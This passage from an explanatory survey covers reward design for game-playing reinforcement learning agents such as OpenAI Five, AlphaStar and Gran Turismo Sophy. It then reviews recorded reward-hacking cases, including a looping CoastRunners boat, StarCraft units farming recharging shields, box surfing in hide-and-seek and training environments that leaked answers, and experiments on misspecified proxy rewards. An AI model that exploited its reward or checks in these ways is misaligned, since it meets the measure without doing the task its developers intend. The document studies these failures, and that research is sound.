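The reward loosely follows potential-based shaping, but the theorem's guarantee does not apply, because a hero keeps the reward for gaining gold even if it later loses the gold.

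### Dota 2 with only a reward for winning

To see how much the shaping mattered, the developers trained a smaller agent without the intermediate rewards. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating on which random play scores 0 and an agent rated 8.3 points higher than its opponent wins about 80% of games. The smaller agent reached 155, compared with about 100 for a hand-written program that could beat beginners and 254 for the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions.

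The agent surprised its developers by learning a long and complicated game from wins and losses alone. However, it needed far more experience than an agent with the shaped reward to reach the same level. It also played the opening less well, although it had learned to coordinate fights near the end. Opening moves are the furthest from the win or loss, so one would expect an agent rewarded only for the outcome to learn them most slowly.

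The experiment changed the discounting as well as the reward. The developers describe discounting by its horizon, the length of a step divided by 1 − γ. The horizon was 180 seconds for the shaped-reward agent and one hour for the win-only agent. A win 20 minutes away keeps about 0.1% of its value with the 180-second horizon and about 72% with the one-hour horizon. The longer horizon was a sensible choice, since the win-only agent had no earlier reward to learn from, but it means the slower learning may not be due to the reward alone.

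This was a single run, but four repeated runs of the standard setup differed by about 2 TrueSkill points, so chance is unlikely to explain a 50-point lead over the hand-written program. The experiment shows that competent play did not require shaping, but it leaves open whether an agent without shaping could have reached the level of OpenAI Five, or what that would have required.

The shaped reward did not fully match winning. While debugging, a team member found by accident that setting 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero made the agent stronger. It won about 55% of its games against the unaltered version, but its shaped return stayed about the same. The developers believe training had missed this improvement because the training algorithm could only follow the shaped reward.

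### AlphaStar starts from human games

AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, learns from a reward of +1, 0 or −1 at the end of each game. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that they did not discount the reward because the goal is to win, whether early or late. Players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies, with about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. An agent that started from random play would have almost no chance of finding a good strategy.

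An outcome reward can discourage the first steps towards a better strategy. Suppose an agent has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries flying units, it will at first use them badly and lose more often, so training pushes it back to ground units before it has learned to use flying units well.

DeepMind therefore used human games to guide training. The agent first learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded games, and imitation alone placed it above 84% of human players. Reinforcement learning then started from this imitator. Throughout this training, the agent was penalized when its action probabilities moved away from the imitator's.

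AlphaStar also received extra rewards, called pseudo-rewards, for following a strategy taken from a human game. One used edit distance to compare the first 20 units and buildings AlphaStar made with those the human player made. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into the other. If the human built a worker, a pylon and a gateway, and AlphaStar left out the pylon, the distance was 1. The other pseudo-reward counted differences in which units, buildings and upgrades appeared at any point in the game. Each was active a quarter of the time. When AlphaStar later played against people, nobody gave it a strategy to follow.

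Vinyals and colleagues tested these kinds of guidance in a simplified setup with one map and one matchup among the game's three playable races. They rated each agent on a scale where a player that does nothing scores 0 and the game's "Very Easy" computer opponent scores 418.

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitator | 1,020 |
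| The same, with the penalty for leaving the imitator | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was weaker than the easiest opponent in the game. Starting reinforcement learning from the agent trained by imitation gave a score only 84 points higher than imitation alone. Adding the penalty raised the score by another 380 points, and adding the human strategies raised it by 140 more. However, the agent received both a description of the strategy and a pseudo-reward for following it, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the pseudo-reward.

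OpenAI's team built its knowledge of Dota 2 into a list of rewards. AlphaStar's reward for winning contains no such knowledge of StarCraft II, but human games shaped the agent's starting point, its choice of actions and the strategies it explored. An outcome reward can therefore make training appear to rely less on human knowledge than it does.

### How the league changes what winning teaches

The same reward for winning can teach an agent different things depending on its opponents. AlphaStar trained in a league made up of current agents and saved copies of past ones. Three main agents, one for each race, trained to beat every agent in the league. Three main exploiters played only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses. Six league exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a less technical account of the project, compares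 the exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws.

The main agents played 35% of their games in ordinary self-play and half against past players, facing the hardest to beat most often. If an agent beats an opponent with probability x, it meets that opponent in proportion to (1 − x)ᵖ, where p is a positive number that the designers choose. With p = 1, an opponent that the agent beats half the time appears five times as often as one it beats 90% of the time, and an opponent that it always beats does not appear. The remaining 15% of games were against players that the main agent could no longer beat and past exploiters.

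With these opponents, a main agent cannot earn a high return by beating many weak opponents while losing to one unusual strategy. In the simplified setup, a league of main agents alone produced a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Ordinary self-play reached 1,519, almost as high as main agents alone, but its agents forgot more about how to beat earlier versions. Their lowest win rate against any earlier version averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture of self-play and past opponents.

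### The Quake III agent evolves its rewards

OpenAI Five's developers chose its reward weights by hand, whereas DeepMind's agent for Quake III Arena learned its own during training. The DeepMind agent played Capture the Flag, in which each team tries to carry the other team's flag back to its own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Players can also send opponents back to their base by "tagging" them.

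*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki et al., 2018) describes a reward with two levels. At the lower level, an agent learns to maximise an internal reward, which assigns a weight to each of 13 events such as picking up a flag, tagging an opponent or conceding a capture. At the upper level, evolution changes these weights and selects agents only for winning.

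The developers trained 30 agents at once, each starting with random weights on its internal rewards. From time to time, the training program compared one agent with another. If the first agent was too weak, it copied the other's policy and reward weights. Each copied reward weight then had a 5% chance of rising or falling by a fifth. Over about 450,000 games, reward weights that helped agents win spread through the population.

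The evolved weights changed as the agents improved. Early in training, the agents received a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag, the first step towards scoring. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled. Over the same period, the agents spent more time defending their own base.

The developers still supplied the list of 13 events and decided whether each was good or bad. Evolution only raised or lowered a weight by a fifth, so it could change the size of a reward but never turn it into a penalty.

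Jaderberg and colleagues compared the agent with simpler versions. An agent trained by self-play learned nothing when it was rewarded only for winning or losing. It learned when it was rewarded with Quake's own points, such as 6 for capturing a flag and 1 for picking one up, but stayed below strong human players. The full agent surpassed them, but it also had a different network and learned alongside a population of other agents.

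A cleaner comparison kept the population and the simpler network and changed only the rewards. The developers tested the agents on a version of the game without opponents, where two players collect flags. Agents rewarded with Quake's own points scored 14 flags per match, and agents with evolved rewards scored 23. This supports evolving the weights, but only for movement and teamwork, because the test involved no combat.

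Discounting may explain why the win-only Quake agent failed when OpenAI's win-only agent did not. The Quake agents made 15 decisions a second with γ = 0.99, so a win 30 seconds away kept about 1% of its value, and a win five minutes away kept practically none. OpenAI's win-only agent had a horizon of an hour. The Quake result therefore does not show that a reward for winning is always too sparse for a game of this length. Discounting may also explain why the evolved rewards were useful. They gave an agent with a short horizon something to pursue within the next few seconds, while evolution selected for winning the whole match.

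### Gran Turismo Sophy has to race fairly

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) presents Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that Sony AI built for a realistic racing game. A racing driver has to be fast without forcing others off the road.

Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* describes the reward of an agent trained to minimise its lap time. Every tenth of a second, the agent receives a reward for the distance it has covered, measured along the centre of the track. With this reward alone, the agent could get more reward by cutting across the grass on the inside of a bend, because this moves the car along the centre line faster than staying on the road. The designers therefore added terms for staying on the track and avoiding barriers.

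According to *Fast and Daring Wins the Race*, a summary of the Sophy project, the agent received rewards for travelling and for gaining ground on opponents, and penalties for skidding, touching a wall, leaving the course, colliding with an opponent and letting an opponent gain ground. If gaining and losing ground carry equal weight, the agent earns nothing by repeatedly dropping back and overtaking the same car.

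Racing etiquette is harder to express as a reward, because it depends on who caused a collision. A penalty for every collision also punishes a driver who is hit from behind. If the penalty is large, an agent could learn to stay away from other cars and give up fair chances to overtake, while a small penalty could teach it to shove other cars whenever the gain outweighs the penalty. Sophy's designers added further penalties for situations in which a driver is typically at fault, so that careless driving was penalized more heavily than unlucky collisions.

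This is still a proxy for fairness, because a reward function can only apply the conditions its designers wrote down, whereas a human race official can consider the circumstances of an unusual crash. Sophy beat the lap times of three of the world's top drivers in time trials, but those trials had no opponents, so they did not test whether the etiquette rewards worked.

### Hand-set weights in a small strategy game

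Gym-μRTS is a simple strategy game that researchers can use without a large computing budget. Players harvest resources, produce units and destroy the enemy. Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021), in *Gym-μRTS*, gave their agents these rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Win or loss | +10 or −10 |
| Producing a combat unit | +4 |
| Producing a worker | +1 |
| Harvesting a resource | +1 |
| Issuing a valid attack | +1 |
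| Constructing a building | +0.2 |

Huang and colleagues chose the weights by hand "with very little tuning", and cite OpenAI Five's reward as a similar design. Unlike OpenAI Five's, though, the reward they describe doesn't subtract the enemy's rewards or decay over the game. A win is worth as much as two and a half combat units, and discounting lowers the value of a distant win further. With γ = 0.99, a win more than about 90 steps away is worth less than one combat unit now. They kept the reward for winning modest because, in their experience, very large rewards can make training worse.

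Their best agent trained for about 60 hours on a single machine and won 91% of its games against 13 other programs. It played on one map and always started from the same corner. The reward was therefore good enough for strong play in that setting.

However, a high shaped return did not reliably predict winning. Huang and colleagues trained each version of the agent four times from different random starting points. The four runs usually ended with similar shaped returns but sometimes had very different win-loss records.

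Agents that gave orders to the whole army at once earned a much higher shaped return than agents that gave orders to one unit at a time, but they did not win much more often. Their higher return came from building more barracks, producing more combat units and harvesting more efficiently.

### The limits of builders' reports

A report on a successful agent shows that its reward was good enough, given everything else that went into training, but rarely shows which parts of the reward were needed. OpenAI's developers wrote their reward at the start of the project, based on their familiarity with Dota 2, and made only small changes afterwards. Experts in the game would probably choose to reward many of the same events, but their agreement would not show that 0.006 is the right reward for gold, or that the agent needs a reward for gold at all.

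The developers noticed that their heroes tended to move as a group of five, which won fights but left resources elsewhere on the map uncollected. They assigned each hero to certain areas and subtracted 0.15 from its reward for every second it spent outside them. An agent they later trained without these assignments learned about as well, so the penalty mattered little even though it was part of a winning design.

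Such tests are scarce because training is expensive. OpenAI Five trained over ten months in a single run, so most of the team's comparisons used much smaller runs and covered only about the first week of training. A setting that helps early in training may not help once the agent is skilled, as the changing effect of team spirit suggests.

Whether a reward works well may also depend on the order of training. When the developers trained a second agent from the start with the final version of the game, the item Divine Rapier made it worse. A hero who dies drops this valuable item, and an enemy can pick it up. The first agent did not have this problem, perhaps because the item arrived only after the developers had raised team spirit to 1. They did not test this explanation.

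Comparing reports does not isolate the effect of reward design, because the agents also differ in their games, algorithms, computing power and use of human data. AlphaZero's success with an outcome reward is no evidence that OpenAI Five could have dropped its intermediate rewards, since AlphaZero also used search. It is also uncertain how far a result extends beyond one game. In the *Peer Review File* for the Sophy paper, one referee called the work methodologically sound but questioned whether the result was general enough for *Nature*.

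Developers' reports also do not isolate any of the six transfer factors, and most test an agent only in the game it trained on. They do show that some rewards are easier to reuse than others. A reward for winning can be used in any game with a winner, but rewards for gold, flags or barracks have no meaning in chess. Developers who rely on shaped rewards therefore have to write new ones for each game, even if they keep the training method.

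## Recorded cases of agents exploiting a reward or a game

Reports on successful agents mention failures mostly in passing. To find them, Dharna and colleagues asked AI researchers for stories in which a system had surprised its creators. They collected 26 cases, 16 from new first-hand accounts by the researchers involved and ten from interviews, papers and blog posts. Some are successes, such as an unexpected winning move in Go. The failures include a robot hand that fooled human judges, an agent for the game NetHack with a model-written reward, and the game agents described below.

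### Faulty rewards and faulty environments

Dharna and colleagues sort reward hacking by whether the fault lies in the reward or the environment. When the reward is faulty, the agent plays within the game's intended rules but earns reward for the wrong thing, and developers fix this by changing what it is rewarded for. When the environment is faulty, the reward may be sensible, but a bug or a missing limit lets the agent earn it without doing the task. Developers then fix the bug or add the limit.

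Exploiting a reward and exploiting a game are hard to separate because the reward and the environment define the task together. For example, the designers of the five-square game could fix the coin loop by changing either one.

OpenAI's developers faced the same choice with a simulated game of hide-and-seek. In an early version, the playing area had no edge and the hiders had a head start. The hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The developers then enclosed the area and penalised agents for leaving it. Dharna and colleagues class this as a faulty environment but say it could have gone in either group, and their labels partly reflect which repair the developers chose.

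### A boat that never finishes the race

Most people who play CoastRunners try to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, but not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI used these points as the reward, assuming that a high score would reflect good racing.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets repeatedly, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. Even so, the agent scored about 20% more than human players on average, and more than was possible by completing the course normally.

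OpenAI did not report a fix, but it suggested three possible approaches. The agent could imitate human players, most of whom try to finish the race. People could rate the agent's play. Or a program could infer a sensible reward from many similar games, although it might infer the wrong one. For example, an agent trained on games with a small penalty for driving off the road might treat this as a minor fault in a new setting where it is a serious one.

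Google DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. Basing the target rewards on potentials, as in the circular track discussed earlier, would have removed any gain from looping. But by OpenAI's account the score did not directly reward progress, so the agent would have had little reason to race unless the developers also rewarded finishing.

### Enemies that are worth more alive

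*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of small battles in StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's built-in program controls the enemy. The true objective is to win as many battles as possible, but the default reward also gives credit for damage and kills.

According to *SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023), a paper on a lighter version of the benchmark, the team earns 1 point for each point of health or shield it removes, 10 for each kill and 200 for a win. The benchmark then rescales the rewards so that they should add up to at most 20.

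Suppose there are five enemies, each with 100 points of health and 50 of shield. The agents earn 750 points for removing all the health and shields, 50 for the kills and 200 for the win, for a total of 1,000. After rescaling, the win is worth 4 and removing a full shield is worth 1. However, the shields of the Protoss, one of StarCraft's races, recharge when nobody hits them for a while, and the agents earn the same reward for removing them again, so removing four recharged shields earns as much as winning. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to spare enemies they could have killed, wait for the shields to recover and attack again.

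Another team also measured this behaviour. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports an algorithm that mastered 13 of the benchmark's 14 battles. In the other, three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five Zealots, which fight at close range. The agents soon won almost every time, but later in training their return rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable.

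The exploit resembles good play, which may explain why the agents found it in this battle. To win, the Stalkers have to shoot, retreat and shoot again. If they stay away a little longer, the shields recharge.

It is unclear how well the developers repaired the fault. Dharna and colleagues say they patched it but do not describe the patch. Yet the other team ran into the exploit two years after the benchmark's release, and Michalski and colleagues still warned in 2023 that recharging could push the return above 20. The reimplementation of the battles in *JaxMARL* (2023) closes the loophole by giving Protoss units extra health instead of shields. Changing the reward could also work. If the team lost a point for every shield point the enemy regained, each cycle of recharging and damage would add up to zero before discounting, and the team would still be rewarded for winning.

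### Staying near the entrance in NetHack

To win NetHack, a player has to fetch an amulet from deep in a dungeon of about 50 levels and bring it back out. Winning is so rare that developers commonly train agents on the game's score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or reaches deeper levels. According to Dharna and colleagues, many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition learned to stay on the early levels and kill monsters there.

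*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, the organisers' report by Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), suggests that people were responsible for some of this. The competition accepted hand-written programs as well as trained agents. Its first ranking criterion was the number of ascensions, but no entry ascended, so entries were ranked by median score.

Each entry had to play many kinds of character, some much weaker than others, and a median score rewards improving the weak ones. If five characters score 500, 1,000, 3,000, 8,000 and 20,000, doubling the top score leaves the median at 3,000, but raising the two lowest to 4,000 lifts it to 4,000.

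Some teams therefore deliberately kept their agents on the top levels, where weak characters were safer. Plots of the levels visited suggest that the best entry in the neural category did this. Its team had trained a network only for fighting and written the exploration rules by hand. The competition is good evidence that score was a poor proxy for ascending, but it doesn't show how many agents learned through training to stay on the top levels.

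The winning program had a median score of 5,300, while human games that end in ascension average 6.98 million. Staying near the entrance probably also caused many characters to starve, because characters that do not explore run out of food. Hambro and colleagues propose a ranking based on achievements along the way to ascending.

### Watching the flowers in Pokémon Red

An agent playing Pokémon Red may take tens of thousands of actions before it earns its first badge. To encourage exploration, the programmer Peter Whidden rewarded an agent whenever the current screen differed enough from all the past screens the program had saved as small copies.

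The agent quickly left the starting room, as intended. It then stayed in one part of the first town, where moving water, animated flowers and people walking around kept combining into new screens. For example, six elements with four possible appearances each can produce 4⁶, or 4,096, different screens without the agent taking a step.

After Whidden raised the threshold for counting a screen as new, the animations no longer earned repeated rewards, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. Too high a threshold could have caused new places to be counted as already seen.

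The exploit also depended on raw pixels. A program that recorded only that flowers were present would not have rewarded their movement. Dharna and colleagues caution that an agent might then find another endless source of novelty in the descriptions.

### A level generator that takes sides

Competition can supply a reward without a hand-written list of events and weights, but it can also go wrong. PAIRED, a 2020 method, uses competition to create training levels automatically. A level generator proposes a level, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, play it. The generator's reward is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's, so if the antagonist scores 8 and the protagonist scores 5, its reward is 3.

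The generator gets no reward for a level that is impossible for both agents or that both play equally well, so it should produce levels that are possible but still too hard for the protagonist. The antagonist also trains to widen the gap between the two agents' performance, while the protagonist trains to close it.

The developers tried this on a robot control task in which the generator could change the robot's joint resistance during an episode. The generator appeared to distinguish the two agents, and it applied stronger forces to the protagonist while making the task easier for the antagonist. This raised the generator's reward without giving the protagonist a useful challenge. Training failed, and Dharna and colleagues do not report a fix.

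The developers never fully established how the generator told the agents apart. The agents may have begun to move through different positions, so that the robot's current position indicated which agent was controlling it.

The difference between the two agents' returns measures skill only if both face the same task. If the generator had been required to fix the forces before either agent moved, it could not have adjusted them to each agent. PAIRED also has three learners, so two can gain at the third's expense, much as three players in Big 2 can hurt the fourth.

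### Bugs and missing limits

After OpenAI's developers enclosed the hide-and-seek area, the hiders learned to build forts from boxes and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. The developers had hoped for inventions of this kind. But the physics simulator also let agents move themselves while off the ground, so seekers learned to climb onto a box, hold it and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. Packt Hub reports that this happened after 380 million games of training, and Quanta Magazine reports that the researchers had not foreseen it. The hiders also learned to push ramps through the outer wall so that the seekers could not use them.

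The reward was not at fault, since a seeker on a moving box does find the hiders. The developers objected to the method because they wanted strategies that a person might try in a real game. The hiders learned to counter surfing by locking every box in place before they built their shelter.

The StarCraft battles also had a fault in the environment. In early experiments with no shaped reward, the agents' reward rose steadily, and the researchers assumed that the agents were learning to fight. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that when the team watched the games, they saw that the units had left the area where the agents could control them and StarCraft's built-in program was fighting for them.

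The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in program could no longer intervene. Samvelyan and colleagues also stopped idle units on the agents' side from counterattacking automatically, to limit the program's influence. The agents received the reward for winning whether they or the built-in program had done the fighting. If the researchers had instead penalised agents for leaving the area, Dharna and colleagues would have classed the case as a faulty reward.

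David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to play the shooting game Doom inside a learned model of the game. One neural network compressed each picture, and another predicted what would come next. Monsters in Doom throw fireballs at the player, and the agent learned to move in ways that made the model predict no fireballs or made them disappear as they began to form. The agent scored well in the model, but a policy like this fails in the real game.

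Ha and Schmidhuber explain that policies like this lead the agent into situations unlike the model's training data, where the model's predictions are wrong. The agent also had access to the model's internal memory, which made the errors easier to exploit. The model and the game had the same goal and controls, so this case nearly isolates a change in the rules as the cause of failed transfer, although the access to internal memory is a second difference.

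A Minecraft agent from OpenAI exploited a fault in both the game and its reward function. The agent first learned from videos of human play, then trained on rewards for obtaining items. If a player clicks on a recipe and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory even though the player hasn't made it. The player can't use the item, but the reward function counted it. The agent collected these rewards and never learned to make the real crafting table it needed for better tools.

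Another version of the agent, which had learned only from the first few minutes of human games, did not fall into this trap. The developers suggest this was because it was already better at gathering materials and making basic tools. Whether a loophole traps an agent can therefore depend on what the agent can already do.

### Why the reward alone does not reveal the fault

Most of these rewards would have worked in a slightly different game. Points for targets don't cause an endless loop if the targets don't reappear, and a reward for new screens is safer if nothing in the game moves by itself. Dharna and colleagues trace reward hacking to how an objective interacts with the environment, the observations and the available actions.

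In the StarCraft battles, recharging shields and a reward for damage were not enough to ruin training. Five of the 13 battles that the 2021 algorithm mastered had Protoss enemies with shields and the same kind of reward. The battle it failed to master also let the agents' units attack from a distance and retreat while the shields recovered.

Developers therefore need to recheck the reward whenever they change the game. Training will not reveal a flaw in the reward, because it reinforces any behaviour that raises the return. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) says that, from the agent's point of view, an exploit is "not a bug, but simply how the environment works".

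Tracking the true objective separately from the reward can help detect exploits. The falling win rate exposed the shield exploit while the return was still rising. But the win rate would not have revealed that units were leaving the battlefield, because the built-in program could win for them. The researchers discovered this only by watching the games.

### What case collections cannot show

A collection of failures cannot show how often agents fail. Dharna and colleagues asked for surprising stories, especially ones that could seem unsafe, and contacted some researchers they already knew had one. Their collection therefore leaves out cases where the reward worked as planned. It also misses exploits that nobody noticed, which may include the ones that look most like good play.

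Dharna and colleagues write that hiders in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game would always win if they ran away forever. Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's findings adds that hiders learned to do this only "in rare cases". Both accounts can be true, but someone who read only the first could easily think the behaviour was typical.

Later accounts of a case can also change its details. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game, whereas OpenAI describes training on it with Universe, its own software for running agents on games. This discrepancy does not affect the lesson about the reward, but it does matter whether the NetHack agents learned to camp or their teams told them to.

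*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers checked their training environments throughout a large training run and made 305 fixes across 114 code repositories. Some environments leaked answers, such as by including the correct solution in a project's version history. Others had broken tasks, such as problems with no text. Not every fix closed a loophole that an agent had used, and many of the environments were for programming, not games. To estimate how often game agents exploit their rewards, researchers would also need to count the training runs without exploits.

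The cases also cannot show which designs prevent exploits. Whidden's agent began to explore after the threshold went up, which is good evidence that the change solved that problem, but it does not show that a higher threshold would help in another game or work better than a different reward. To compare designs, researchers would have to train similar agents in the same game with different rewards.

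## Experiments on writing rewards and on getting them wrong

A researcher who deliberately builds a flaw into a reward can measure the true objective alongside the reward and count the runs in which nothing went wrong. Some of these experiments compare good and bad rewards in the same environment. Others compare rewards written by hand, derived from people's judgements, or generated with a language model.

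### Nine flawed rewards

Most proxy rewards are hackable in theory, as Skalse and colleagues define the term, but agents may never learn the harmful policies these proxies allow during training. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) examined whether more capable agents learn such policies more often.

Pan and colleagues used four simulated environments. Only one was a game, the Atari title Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies. In the others, agents drove cars on a highway, set social-distancing rules during a COVID-19 outbreak, or gave insulin to a patient with diabetes. They wrote nine proxy rewards for these environments. Some gave the right goals the wrong weights, some measured a goal in the wrong way, and one measured a goal on only part of the road. They trained agents on each proxy with neural networks of different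 sizes, the largest having between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration costs too little | No drop |
| Traffic | Lane changes cost too little | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | Only speed near the merge counts | Sudden drop |
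| COVID-19 | Illness costs too little | No drop |
| COVID-19 | Political cost is missing | Sudden drop |
| Riverraid | Jerky flight costs too little | No drop |
| Riverraid | Surviving without shooting replaces points | No drop |
| Diabetes | Medical risk replaces the patient's costs | Gradual drop |

The reward for average speed shows how a sudden drop can happen. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and a tenth, which the agent controls, is waiting to merge. If it merges and all ten slow to 15 metres per second, the average speed is 15. If it stops on the ramp and the other nine drive at 20, the average is 18, but the tenth car never arrives. Agents with small networks merged, but those with networks above a certain size stopped on the ramp. Commute times rose sharply while the proxy reward improved. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change a phase transition. A developer who extrapolated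 from the smaller networks would have expected larger ones to be safe.

Checking that the proxy and the true reward usually rise together would not have caught most of these flaws. Across repeated runs of the same policy, the two were positively correlated in nearly every case, including cases where they diverged during training. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one of five tests, where guessing scores 50%.

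The researchers also varied three kinds of capability other than network size, each in one environment. In traffic, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In the COVID-19 environment, more testing gave the agent better information but slightly lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, under the proxy that penalized jerky flight too little, the true reward rose at first and then fell as training continued, although larger networks had caused no such drop. With the other Riverraid proxy, larger networks improved both rewards, because a plane that survives longer earns more points for passing checkpoints.

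The size of the problem depends partly on what one accepts as the true objective. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a drop in true reward because that reward measures the cost to a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. In the COVID-19 simulation, the larger network kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low by acting early. They count this as a failure because early restrictions are unpopular. Another designer might prefer both results, but the failures in the traffic simulations are harder to dispute.

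Each agent was trained and tested in the same environment, with the same observations, controls and rules, so the design isolates the reward from the other five transfer factors.

### How experts tune a reward by hand

Pan and colleagues wrote bad rewards deliberately, but experts also write them by accident. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found that trial and error was also used in all eight driving projects whose authors described their process.

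Booth and colleagues studied the consequences of reward design in a small grid game called Hungry Thirsty. Food lies in one corner and water in another, with walls in between. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The true objective is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible not hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

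They trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents met the true objective. When they changed one setting of the learning algorithm and repeated the ranking, the results had little in common. The correlation between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 was 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. One reward function gave a reward of 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. During training with this function, agents averaged about 6 steps per game without hunger at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 47 at 0.8.

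Changing the whole algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues compared four algorithms on 107 expert-written rewards, and the correlations between the resulting rankings of the rewards ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. A reward can therefore be overfit to one algorithm. If researchers tune a reward with their own algorithm and then use it to test a rival algorithm, the rival algorithm may perform worse because of the reward.

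Next, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, each had an hour to write a reward and choose an algorithm for the game. Just over half (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy failed the true objective in at least one layout. Most of the rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, and those that failed usually did so when the corners were opposite.

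One participant's reward makes the reason visible. It paid 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for having only one of the two problems, and −0.05 for having both. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but never thirsty, so it collects 0.5 per step. Suppose it walks to the food instead, eats for about ten steps until it becomes thirsty, and walks back. If the food is three steps away, the trip earns roughly

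3 × 0.5 + 10 × 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 11.35

over 16 steps, or 0.71 per step, which beats staying put. If the food is nine steps away, a successful trip earns about 14.05 over 28 steps, or 0.50 per step. That is no better than drinking, and on about six trips in ten the agent becomes thirsty before it reaches the food. The best policy is then never to eat. The same participant had warned during the session that an agent might collect rewards at the water instead of looking for food.

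Here the goal, observations and controls stay the same, but changing the layout is enough to turn a sound reward into a bad one. Most participants (83%) set the reward values by judging how good each situation was in itself, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

Participants also overfitted. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold for "clearly better" was fairly low, at four extra steps without hunger per game, but some differences were much larger. With one algorithm, a participant's discarded reward produced 138,092 steps without hunger over 5,000 training games, while the submitted reward produced 1,031. Overall, 97% of participants shaped the reward, although they didn't need to, since every available algorithm could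 learn from the true objective directly.

These results come from one tiny game and one-hour sessions. A professional team would test a reward for longer, but its game would also have far more than twelve layouts. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) later proposed a measure of how well a reward's ranking of behaviour agrees with a person's preferences. This measure could expose a reward that favours drinking forever, if the person states those preferences accurately.

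### Learning the reward from human comparisons

People who struggle to write a reward may still recognise good play. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents from people's judgements of play, without giving them access to the game's score.

The method trains two networks at once, a policy that plays the game and a reward predictor that supplies the policy's rewards. From time to time, the program shows a person two clips of the agent's play, each one to two seconds long, and the person picks the better one. The program favours pairs on which several versions of the predictor disagree, since those answers should be the most informative. It then adjusts the predictor to fit all the answers so far, and the policy continues to train on the updated rewards.

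To fit the answers, the program adds up the predicted rewards in each clip. If the totals are A and B, it estimates the probability that the person prefers the first clip as

eᴬ / (eᴬ + eᴮ)

With totals of 2 and 1, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is about 0.73. If the person prefers the second clip, the program changes the predictor to raise that clip's total relative to the first clip's.

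The baseline was ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched it. On seven Atari games, Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 comparisons. Agents learned substantially in most of the games but usually fell short of the baseline. In Qbert they never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro they beat the baseline because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. An agent that learned from the score rarely overtook by chance. Each result with human judges came from a single run.

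The judging took between 30 minutes and five hours per task. Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour. It isn't obvious how to write a reward for backflips by hand.

The new weakness is that the predictor is trained only on play that people have judged. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the predictor captured only part of the true reward. Some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and rallied endlessly, much as the CoastRunners boat circled its lagoon. Collecting new comparisons during training fixes this by covering the agent's new behaviour. A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), combined comparisons with recordings of expert play. Pan and colleagues note that the same problem appeared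 there in three games when the predictor stopped updating, with the predicted score rising while the real score stayed low.

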